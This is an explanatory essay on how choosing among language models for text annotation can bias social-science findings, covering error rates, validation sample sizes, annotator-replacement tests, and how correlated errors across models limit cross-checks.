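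But agreement was low in the television study. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the news fragments, Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half, and even the strongest models often differed from the crowd workers' labels. With a validation sample, a researcher would probably have learned not to rely on any of these models. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of model can determine a finding on a difficult task, but it does not show that high agreement can hide a bias.

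Models can disagree even more when a task calls for an open-ended judgement. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, six language models from 2024 and 2025 compared the same pairs of business models. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose option A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose option B 85% of the time.

### How often do conclusions change?

Two reanalyses can't show how common the problem is. To estimate this, Baumann and colleagues gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, hate speech, news articles and children's essays. They ran 18 models on these tasks, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

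They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain a higher proportion of right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

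A model's labels can lead to three kinds of wrong conclusion. They can show a significant difference where the human labels show none (a *false effect*, or Type I error), show no significant difference where the human labels do (a *missed effect*, or Type II error), or show a significant difference in the opposite direction (a *reversed effect*, or Type S error). Only the first can happen when the human labels show no effect, and only the other two when they do. Baumann and colleagues give these two situations equal weight:

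risk of a wrong conclusion = (false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

Each term is a rate calculated within its own situation and averaged over tasks. The table shows the results for four of the models and for randomly assigned labels.

| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
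| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest models did little better than random labels. The risk also depended heavily on the task, ranging for GPT-4o from 2% for recognising humour to 52% for coding locations in children's essays. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated size of that effect was off by about 40% on average.

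Higher agreement was associated with fewer wrong conclusions, but the association was usually weak. The correlation between a set-up's F1 and its wrong conclusions was negative in all 37 tasks, ranging from −0.02 to −0.46 with a median of −0.13, although in three tasks it was not statistically significant. When F1 was below 0.5, the risk of a wrong conclusion was typically above 40%.

A high F1 did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, about housewives in essays by eleven-year-olds, some set-ups with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues used *weighted F1*, which counts each label in proportion to how common it is, so, like accuracy, it can be high when a model does badly on a rare label.

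They also used a regression to find what best predicts a wrong conclusion. All the predictors together explained 15% of the total variation. Of that explained variation, 57% was due to whether a significant difference had been found, 21% to the task, 10% to the distance from the significance threshold, and 7.7% to F1. F1 therefore accounted for about 1% of the total variation.

Agreement may matter more than this result suggests. It is hard to predict from any variable whether a single test will come out right or wrong. The regression also included the task and the model, which can account for some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to differences in F1.

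A more practical measure is how much a researcher gains by testing models before choosing one. Baumann and colleagues found that picking the best performer on a human-labelled sample reduced the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the best performer in 49% of cases, so testing made no difference in those. The average reduction in the remaining cases must therefore have been about eight points. Testing is worthwhile, but most of the risk remains.

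### What counts as a wrong conclusion?

The 31% figure partly depends on how Baumann and colleagues define an error. Suppose the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06. The two estimates may be almost identical, but only the first is significant, so the comparison counts as a missed effect. Many of the errors are borderline cases like this. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the rate of false effects approached 70%.

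Baumann and colleagues tested whether the regression coefficient based on the model's labels differed significantly from the one based on human labels. For GPT-4o, the two differed in 61% of the wrong conclusions, and in only 45% of the false effects. The rest could be borderline cases, but some of the datasets are small, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The definition of a wrong conclusion also leaves out some bias. In 28% of the cases where GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, its coefficient still differed significantly from the human one.

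This second test comes closer to measuring bias, and strong models have a smaller advantage on it. GPT-4o's coefficients differed significantly from the human ones in 37% of all hypotheses, compared with 35% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 42% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B was about six points on this test, compared with 19 points when measured by wrong conclusions.

Many of the missed effects may have occurred because attenuation reduced statistical power, rather than because the models' errors favoured one group. In these tests, the models labelled the same texts as the human coders, between 150 and 10,000 per task. In a large assessment, a model labels far more. The extra texts would make many shrunken but real differences detectable, so fewer effects would be missed, but they would also produce more false effects by making small biases statistically significant.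 The 31% figure therefore should not be read as a forecast for a large assessment, where false effects would probably make up more of the errors.

The hypotheses vary in how realistic they are. About half compare groups already recorded in the data, such as male and female authors. The others divide the texts by length, at random, or by whether they contain a certain word. Splitting by a word may be a harsh test, because the word itself may affect the model's output. Splitting at random is a mild test, because a model's errors should not differ systematically between random groups.

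Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct. They removed texts on which the coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than usual. When they allowed for chance variation in the results from human labels, they found more false effects and fewer missed ones, but the overall risk changed little. A second team of human coders would sometimes reach a different conclusion too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 31% is specific to language models.

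### Which errors does agreement prevent?

Higher agreement went with fewer wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' tests, but Stolwijk and colleagues found no such benefit. The results may differ because agreement protects against some errors much better than others.

In the table above, moving from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B cuts missed effects from 59% to 32% and reversed effects from 16% to 5%, but false effects stay at 26%. Across all 18 models, the rate of false effects ranges only from 26% to 33%.

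Random labels rarely produce false effects, because they contain no information that could differ between two groups. As a model improves, its labels capture more of what the researcher wants to measure, so they reveal more real effects. But other differences between the groups, such as style or topic, can also affect the labels and produce false effects.

Both of the smaller studies fit this pattern. In the YouTube data, the human labels showed no significant relation between rationality and satire, so the only possible error about significance was a false positive, and better agreement did not prevent it. In the reading trial, the human scores showed a clear effect, and so did the scores from all eight models.

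The link between agreement and correct conclusions is easier to see when models differ widely in quality, and Baumann and colleagues included some very weak ones. Among the seven they class as top models, the risk of a wrong conclusion only ranges from 31% to 35%. For a researcher choosing between several good models, a small lead in F1 is therefore weak evidence of a better result.

Larger gaps in agreement are more informative. In the study of Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, Ashwin and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' own labels. These classifiers predicted the sociologists' labels more accurately than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did and introduced much less bias. The language models' errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed.

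When agreement is close to perfect, there is little room for bias. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had open-weight models prepare survey data for analysis, a task with exact right answers. The datasets from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced all six regression coefficients exactly. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, made a recoding error that changed an income difference from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked plausible, so only a comparison with the correct values revealed the error. Most concepts in social science are too open to interpretation for models to reach near-perfect agreement.

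Sometimes a model's bias raises its score. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested how well models detect errors in clinical text, using 15 models on each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, models that reported errors more often tended to have higher F1 scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96.

F1 doesn't count the correct texts that a model rightly passes. A program that reports an error in every text has perfect recall, and if half the texts contain errors, its F1 is 0.67. On one dataset, the three models with the highest F1 were all small: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. None was among the top three on a second measure, which counts both catching errors and passing correct texts. Choosing by F1 would have favoured models that report too many errors, and so overstated how common errors are.

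### Tests with models from 2026

The three main studies tested models from 2024 and 2025. The closest to a replication with newer models is by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma 4, Llama and Mistral on three political science datasets. They also used RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on human labels.

For each dataset, they ran the same regression many times, changing only the source of the labels, and compared the coefficients with those from the human labels. For the tweets labelled civil or uncivil, for example, the regression estimated whether one party's politicians were more uncivil than the other's, controlling for each politician's gender and chamber.

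The choice of model could still reverse the sign of a coefficient, and most of the models' labels biased the results. The best-performing model often, but not reliably, gave a more accurate measure. Recent models still make many mistakes on these hard tasks. At least one of six set-ups mislabelled 46% of the tweets, and RoBERTa, which often outperformed the newer models, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.72 on them. The chapter is therefore good evidence that newer models can still bias results on difficult concepts, but it covers only three datasets and can't show whether the overall rate of wrong conclusions has fallen since Baumann and colleagues' tests.

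Even among current models, some biases appear in one and not in another. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studied whether models fall back on what they remember from training when a text doesn't contain enough evidence for a label. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such effect in any of ten comparisons. The researchers had specified 30 predictions in advance, including that Claude would show no effect, and 29 held on data they had set aside.

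Such differences can change a study's findings. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes models that are too lenient, which would make an online platform look safer than it is, and models that choose neutral labels too often, which would make public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switched from one kind of model to the other halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion without changing anything else.

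## How should a model be selected if the aim is an unbiased finding?

Comparing candidate models with expert labels is still worth doing because it rules out models and prompts that do the task badly. For example, the prompt that told Llama 3.1 to play a political scientist more than halved its F1 score. Without testing that prompt, a researcher would have had no reason to distrust it.

But the best-scoring model can still make most of its mistakes in one direction. Model A from the earlier example never labels a civil speech uncivil but misses 30% of the uncivil ones, so it understates incivility by six percentage points. The best-scoring model's mistakes can also fall mainly on one group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the examples of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on some groups'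 language. And if every candidate takes sarcasm literally, all their scores drop by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't reveal the problem.

Running a model several times doesn't reveal these errors either. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles five times each. The models gave the same label all five times on 90% to 98% of the articles, but their accuracy against a data provider's labels was only 76% to 88%, so they must have repeated some mistakes in all five runs.

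Expert labels can reveal one-sided errors, as long as the experts don't make the same ones. The researcher has to use the labels to measure which way the model errs, as well as how often.

### A random sample in two parts

The first step is to draw the validation sample at random from the collection that the model will label. Megahed and colleagues recommend a sample with equal numbers from each class and plenty of difficult cases. That suits their purpose of testing how consistent models are, but it distorts the balance of mistakes. In the earlier example, a balanced sample made the unbiased Model B seem to understate incivility by nine points. If a label is very rare, a researcher can still oversample documents that probably have it, but must record each document's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

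The next step is to split the sample at random into one part for choosing a model and another for testing the winner. The winner needs a separate test because its score in the comparison is usually too high. Suppose a researcher tests ten models on 200 documents, and each model's true accuracy is 85%. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so some will be above 85% and others below. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average. The winner will therefore appear about 89% accurate, although it is no better than the others.

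Real models share many errors, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the top score is less inflated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). The winner's average score would be 87.7% with a correlation of 0.5, and 86.7% with a correlation of 0.8. When there are only two labels, researchers can calculate the correlation from how often the models disagree. Two models that are 85% accurate and err independently give different labels to 25.5% of documents. If they differ on half as many, the correlation is 0.5.

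Trying more prompts increases the inflation. The top score among 50 independent candidates would average almost 91%, although different prompts for the same model are far from independent.

More documents should usually go to testing than to choosing the model. Suppose 160 documents are used to choose, and two models label 13% of them differently. The researcher could then reliably tell the models apart only if their accuracy differed by at least five or six percentage points. That is enough to discard the poor candidates, and a larger sample would mostly help to separate models of similar accuracy.

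### Measuring the direction of error

The chosen model then labels the test documents, and the researcher calculates its false positive and false negative rates for each class. In a random sample of 540 speeches, about 108 would be uncivil. Model A would miss about 32 of them, for an estimated false negative rate of 30%, give or take nine percentage points. It would mislabel none of the 432 civil speeches, which puts its false positive rate below 1%. The researcher can use these two rates to predict how the bias would change in a collection with more or less incivility.

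The researcher estimates the bias by averaging the errors over all the test documents, counting false positives as +1 and false negatives as −1. For Model A, the average would be about −6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to −4.

For a linear regression, the researcher instead regresses the errors on the study's explanatory variables, which estimates the bias in each coefficient. In the earlier example, Model A misses 10 of the government's speeches and 50 of the opposition's, so it overstates the gap between them by eight points. A test sample with 270 speeches from each side would give an interval of roughly four to twelve points, which is clear evidence of differential error.

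In a logistic regression the errors aren't simply additive, so the researcher needs to fit the regression with both sets of labels. Baumann and colleagues stacked the human and model labels in one dataset and tested whether the effect of the explanatory variable depended on the source of the label. They clustered the standard errors by text because each text appeared twice.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because a small sample can miss a large bias. Suppose a researcher tests Model A on 100 random speeches. Its mistakes all go in the same direction, so the bias is significant at the 5% level only if the model makes at least six. (An unbiased model that made six mistakes would make them all in the same direction about 3% of the time.) In 44% of such samples, Model A makes fewer than six mistakes and would pass as unbiased.

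It is safer to decide how much bias is acceptable and accept the model only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The limit depends on the size of the expected finding. A two-point error in the gap between two parties could be acceptable if the expected gap is eight points, but not if it is two.

### How many expert labels does this take?

The number of labels depends on how often the model errs, how one-sided its errors are and how precise the estimate needs to be:

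labels needed = 1.96² × (error rate − bias²) / margin²

Model A has an error rate of 0.06 and a bias of −0.06, so estimating its bias to within two percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.0564 / 0.0004, or about 540 labels. To compare its bias in two groups with the same precision, a researcher needs about 1,080 labels in each group, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both estimates. The table assumes that the model makes about the same number of mistakes in each group.

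| Margin of error (95% confidence) | Labels to estimate Model A's bias | Labels to compare its bias in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 90 | 170 in each |
| ±3 points | 240 | 480 in each |
| ±2 points | 540 | 1,080 in each |
| ±1 point | 2,170 | 4,330 in each |

Model B has no bias, but it would take about 960 labels to show this to within two points, because it makes more mistakes.

These numbers are much higher than the 100 to 200 documents that researchers often use for validation. With a sample of that size, researchers can detect a large bias but can't establish that a bias is small. The precision they usually plan for is also too low. Megahed and colleagues, for example, choose a sample size to estimate an agreement coefficient to within 0.10 at 90% confidence. A margin of ten points is too wide to detect Model A's six-point bias.

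*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5–10% of the collection and describes this as enough to correct for bias. But the number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the collection, unless the collection is small. For half a million speeches, 5% is 25,000 labels, many more than most studies need, while for a collection of 2,000 it is only 100.

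Checking a trend takes an especially large number of labels. Suppose Model A's bias drifted steadily over thirty years, and the researcher spread the test sample evenly across those years. Estimating the total drift to within two points would take about 6,500 labels. Labeling 1,080 speeches from the first year and 1,080 from the last would be just as precise but would miss any problem in the years between.

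Researchers who can't collect that many labels can still report the interval they get. With 540 labels split evenly between two parties, they could estimate how much Model A's bias differs between the parties to within about four points. Readers could then judge whether an error of that size would change the finding.

### Should the least biased model win?

With 200 expert labels, a researcher who chose the model with the lower estimated bias would pick Model B over Model A about 97% of the time, if the two models' errors were independent. Model B is the better choice for estimating the overall share of uncivil speeches.

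Bias alone is a poor criterion, though. If 20% of speeches are uncivil, a program that called a random 20% of them uncivil would get the overall share right, but its labels would contain no information, so it would report about the same level of incivility for every party and every year. The measure of bias therefore has to match the result being studied. For a study of party differences, the relevant measure is the error in the estimated gap between the parties.

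A sensible rule is to discard models below a minimum level of agreement with experts, then pick the remaining model with the smallest estimated bias in the downstream result. If several models are about equally biased, the one with the highest agreement is best. Agreement becomes the main criterion if the researcher plans to correct the result with expert labels, because the correction removes the average error.

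Choosing the model with the smallest measured bias also makes its bias look smaller than it is. If ten models all had a bias of −6 points and independent errors, the chosen model would appear to have a bias of only about −3.4 points in a sample of 200. The final estimate must therefore come from the test part of the sample.

The researcher should also fix the rule before seeing any results from the full collection, because the choice of model gives a lot of freedom to shape a finding. Baumann and colleagues tested combinations of 18 models and several prompts. At least one combination produced a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in about 68%. With only the seven strongest models, the figures were still about 70%, 68% and 20%. Even an honest researcher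 may use this freedom, since it is tempting to keep adjusting the prompt until the results look plausible.

A rule that uses the downstream result is especially open to this abuse. The researcher should compare the model's result with the experts' result on the same documents, never with the finding the researcher expects. The written plan should list the candidate models and prompts, the minimum agreement, the largest acceptable bias, the groups and periods to check, and what happens if no model passes.

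A researcher who tests for bias in many groups may reject an unbiased model by chance. With 13 groups and independent tests at the 5% level, an unbiased model has a 49% chance of failing at least one test. The plan should therefore include a correction for multiple tests.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Some researchers use a formal test to decide whether a model agrees with humans well enough to replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that compares the model with each human coder in turn. The test needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 documents.

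The test sets one coder aside and treats the others as the standard. For each document, it checks whether the model or the excluded coder agrees better with the others. It then calculates the percentage of documents on which the model does at least as well as the excluded coder, and the percentage on which the coder does at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

The model beats that coder if its percentage is significantly higher than the coder's percentage minus an allowance, ε, which is included because model labels are much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Researchers repeat the comparison for every coder, with a correction for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

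Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some type of prompt.

A pass supports the claim that the model is about as good as one more coder from the same group, once its lower cost is taken into account. It doesn't show that the model's labels will give an unbiased result. Suppose three experts agree on the labels for all 100 speeches, and Model A misses six of the 20 uncivil ones. Model A matches the experts' labels on 94 speeches, while each expert matches the other two on all 100. The difference of 0.06 is below the allowance of 0.2, so Model A beats all three experts under the test.

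Even a model that found only seven of the 20 uncivil speeches would pass if it labeled no civil speeches as uncivil, but it would put the share of uncivil speeches at 7% instead of 20%. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, which reweights the documents and should make such a model less likely to pass.

Replacing one coder with a model is also different from replacing all of them. In a team, one coder's leniency may offset another's strictness, but if a single model labels the whole collection, its bias affects every label.

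The test's score for ranking models is the average share of documents on which a model does at least as well as a coder. On tasks with discrete labels, this score ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did, so choosing by either would usually select the same model, with the same bias.

The exception was a dataset in which human experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of them a 5. Mistral 7B's ratings were similarly skewed, but the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Mistral was the only model to pass the test for factual consistency. It was probably also the least biased model for estimating how many summaries deserve a 5, even though its ratings across the whole dataset had the lowest correlation with the experts' (0.12).

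Baumann and colleagues compared the test with their own measure of wrong conclusions on the five tasks where human coders disagreed on some labels. On most of these tasks, models with a higher ranking score led to fewer wrong conclusions. The share of coders a model beat, which decides whether it passes, predicted wrong conclusions less well. They concluded that passing does not guarantee a correct conclusion in the later analysis. Five tasks are too few to show how often a model that passes will lead to a wrong conclusion, but the example of Model A shows why this can happen.

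### A newer version of the test

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that doesn't require the same coders to label every document. The new test draws three human labels for each document, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. About 100 documents are often enough.

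Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each model, 47% of the model-dataset combinations passed. The test is good at rejecting inaccurate models. On a set of images with known correct labels, it passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

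But the criterion is still agreement, so a biased model can pass. Suppose the coders are all like Model B. They are 90% accurate, have no overall bias and err independently. Their alpha would be 0.47. Replacing one of them with Model A would raise it to 0.52, because Model A makes fewer mistakes. With enough documents, Model A would pass despite its bias.

A model can also pass the test for the whole group of coders while agreeing poorly with some of them. Omar and colleagues examined safety ratings that people in 13 overlapping demographic groups gave to a chatbot's replies. Four models passed when the test used everyone's ratings. In separate tests for each group, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed for Latino raters.

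Whether a model is biased depends on whose judgement its labels are supposed to represent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that a model can be asked to approximate a domain expert, a particular group of annotators or a range of perspectives, and that these are different targets. A researcher needs to choose one before collecting the expert labels.

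## What does it show when another model gives the same finding?

If a second model gives the same finding, the finding is probably not a quirk of the first model. It can still be wrong, because language models share many of their errors, and comparing models that make the same error won't reveal it. The comparison is worth running anyway, because it needs no new expert labels and can expose a model-specific artefact before anyone publishes it.

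### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

Running the same model again hardly counts as a check. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models judge the same pairs of answers several times. The Qwen3 models' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 from one run to the next. Taking the majority verdict of five runs raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

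The weakest useful check is to use a second model to relabel a part of the collection large enough to reveal a difference in the finding. Suppose two models label 13% of speeches differently. Relabelling 5,000 random speeches would measure the difference between the two models' estimates of the overall share of incivility to within about one percentage point. Measuring the difference between their estimates of the gap between two parties with the same precision would take about 20,000 speeches.

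A stronger check is to rerun the whole analysis with the second model's labels and compare the sizes of the two downstream estimates, not just whether each is significant. A formal test of the difference has to account for both models having labelled the same documents.

Using several models from different developers is stronger again, because models from the same company tend to share somewhat more errors.

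The most thorough check is a *multiverse analysis*, which reports the result under every reasonable combination of model and prompt. With five models and four prompts, readers would see 20 estimates and could tell whether the finding holds across all of them or depends on one model or prompt. Baumann and colleagues recommend publishing the effect sizes and p-values from all combinations instead of a single estimate. The analysis should include only combinations that reach a minimum level of agreement with experts, since failing to find an effect with nearly random labels is little evidence that the effect isn't real.

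If 19 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt in a multiverse analysis show an effect, the evidence is much weaker than 19 independent studies would be, because results from four prompts on the same model mostly repeat that model's errors. Grouping the results by model makes this repetition easier to see.

### Comparing findings rather than labels

Two models whose labels usually match can give different findings, and two that often disagree can give the same one. Many researchers compare models by how often their labels match, which can therefore mislead. Suppose two models agree on 980 of 1,000 speeches, half of them from each party. If the remaining 20 all come from the governing party, and one model labels them uncivil while the other labels them civil, the models' estimates of the gap between the parties differ by four points. Two other models could disagree about 200 speeches and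 give the same gap, if the disagreements balance out within each party.

In one astronomy project, language models agreed poorly on labels but much better on findings. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested systems that generate research questions from older papers. A language model then used later papers to label each question by whether astronomers had answered it, made progress on it or ignored it. GPT-4.1's labels agreed poorly with those of GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.34) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.20).

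Mao then checked whether four conclusions about the systems held under each of the three judges. Of the 12 results, nine supported the original conclusion and three were ties in which the judge never used the relevant label for either system. The results from all three judges supported the main conclusion that a system does better when it first finds contradictions between papers and then has a language model phrase the questions than when a language model invents the questions itself.

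The check was limited to 40 questions per system and three models from one developer, and a tie provides no support for a conclusion. Still, a researcher looking only at the kappas would have expected a much worse result. Disagreement over labels sometimes does more harm, as the opposite findings about Russian state television show.

When the finding changes, the researcher still has to find out why. Yang and colleagues point out that a new judge may be more capable, have a different bias or fail on a different part of the data. The software that extracts the verdict from the model's answer may also have handled the new model's format badly. The researcher can't tell which of these explanations apply from the two models' accuracy scores alone.

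### Naming the models in advance

A researcher who can choose which models to report can make almost any check succeed. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Their results also imply that for about 59% of these hypotheses, a researcher could have found a significant difference in either direction by choosing a different combination.

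Requiring a second model to give the same finding barely helps if the researcher chooses both models after seeing the results. When only the seven best models were used, at least one gave a false effect for 69.7% of the same hypotheses, and at least two did so with the same prompt for 61.1%. For that 61.1%, a dishonest researcher could have reported the false effect along with a second model that appeared to confirm it.

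A researcher can remove this freedom by registering a dated plan before labelling the collection. The plan specifies the exact model versions and prompts, which result is the main one, and what will count as the same finding, for example a gap in the same direction and at least half as large. The researcher then reports every result the plan lists.

A researcher who had committed to GPT-4o in advance would have faced a 26% risk of finding a false effect, compared with 70% for someone free to search among the seven best models. Requiring a second model, also named in advance, to show the same effect would reduce the risk further, to about 7% or less if the two models' errors were unrelated, but hardly at all if they made the same errors.

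Registration does not reduce any model's bias. It also can't stop someone from running the models first and filing the plan later, which is tempting when labelling is cheap and fast.

A much stricter rule is to claim an effect only if every combination in the multiverse analysis shows it. For 95.3% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of a top model and a prompt correctly found no difference. The strict rule would therefore have produced false effects for at most 4.7% of these hypotheses, close to the 5% that a significance test is meant to allow.

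However, the rule misses most real effects. For 68.1% of them, at least one combination showed no significant difference, so the rule would have detected fewer than a third, compared with about 64% for GPT-4o alone. The rule may suit a surprising claim that would do harm if false, but it is too strict for most research.

In the remaining 4.7% of cases, every combination showed an effect that the human labels did not. In some of these, the effect may have narrowly missed significance with the human labels. In others, the models probably shared an error.

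### Why comparing models can't reveal a shared error

Each model's result can be split into three parts, leaving random sampling error aside:

result of model *m* = truth + shared bias + own bias of model *m*

The shared bias is the average bias of the models in the comparison, and each model's own bias is its departure from that average. Subtracting one model's result from another's gives

result 1 − result 2 = own bias 1 − own bias 2

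The truth and the shared bias both cancel out. A comparison between models therefore contains no information about either.

Suppose three models classify 13%, 14% and 15% of speeches as uncivil, when the true figure is 20%. The shared bias is −6 percentage points, and the models' own biases are −1, 0 and +1. A researcher who sees only the three results will probably conclude that the true figure is about 14%. The results would be the same if the true figure were 14% and the shared bias were zero. Adding ten more models with the same shared bias would make 14% look more certain.

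The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups, where what matters is the models' shared bias in the gap. A shared bias that is equal for both parties doesn't change the gap. But if every model scores sarcasm as if it were sincere, and the opposition is more sarcastic than the government, the models will all make the opposition look more civil than it is.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* contains examples of both kinds of bias. It tested three small models with downloadable weights, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about seven billion parameters. It ran each model with four prompts on tweets that people had already labelled.

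The models erred in different directions on offensive language. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets but labelled just 3% of the inoffensive ones as offensive. The corresponding rates were 31% and 17% for Mistral, and 26% and 18% for Qwen. If these error rates held in a collection where 20% of tweets were offensive, the estimated share would be about 8% with Zephyr, 27% with Mistral and 29% with Qwen. A researcher who ran Zephyr and either of the others would notice the problem from the gap between their estimates.

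The next table shows the lowest and highest share that each model reported across the four prompts on two other tasks.

| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that oppose abortion | 67.5% | 25.0–29.6% | 37.1–53.9% | 40.7–47.1% |
| Hate speech | 43.0% | 36.6–47.0% | 65.0–75.2% | 67.8–70.6% |

All 12 combinations understated opposition to abortion. With the plainest prompt, Mistral and Qwen both put it at 43.9%, so a researcher who used one to check the other would have found that they agreed, even though the figure was 23.6 points too low. With that prompt, the three models shared a bias of −28.9 points. Zephyr's own bias was −10.7 points, and Mistral's and Qwen's were +5.3 each. A full multiverse analysis would have given a range of 25% to 54%, which doesn't include the correct figure.

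The hate speech results show why the majority result among models is unreliable. With the plainest prompt, Mistral and Qwen labelled 75.2% and 70.6% of the tweets as hateful, while Zephyr labelled 43.0%, the same share as the human labels. A researcher who trusted the two models that agreed would have discarded the correct figure. Zephyr's figure was correct only because its errors happened to cancel out, as it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and labelled 24% of the others as hateful.

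These are small, older models, and the abortion task had only 280 tweets. Their macro-F1 on it ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, so a careful researcher might have rejected all three. Current models probably share smaller biases on such a task, but those biases would affect the results in the same way.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

Even models from different developers make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

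Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. On the same leaderboard, two models from one company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies, after allowing for their accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. The most accurate models, which a researcher would most like to use for a check, shared the most errors.

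Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra measurements. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the *effective number of models* is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of k errors varies as much as the average of n_eff independent errors would. n_eff equals k when r is zero and falls to one when r is one, because all the models then make the same errors. For any r above zero, n_eff cannot exceed 1/r, so adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

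In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of independent models (n_eff) of 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise n_eff to about 2.6 at most. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

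The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was correct for 90.9% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Most of these models would therefore probably overestimate how often sentences contradict each other by a similar amount.

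Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even more overlap among newer models. They asked models to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the correct choice was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

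| Models tested on the same 400 pairs | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three, three Gemini models and the five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

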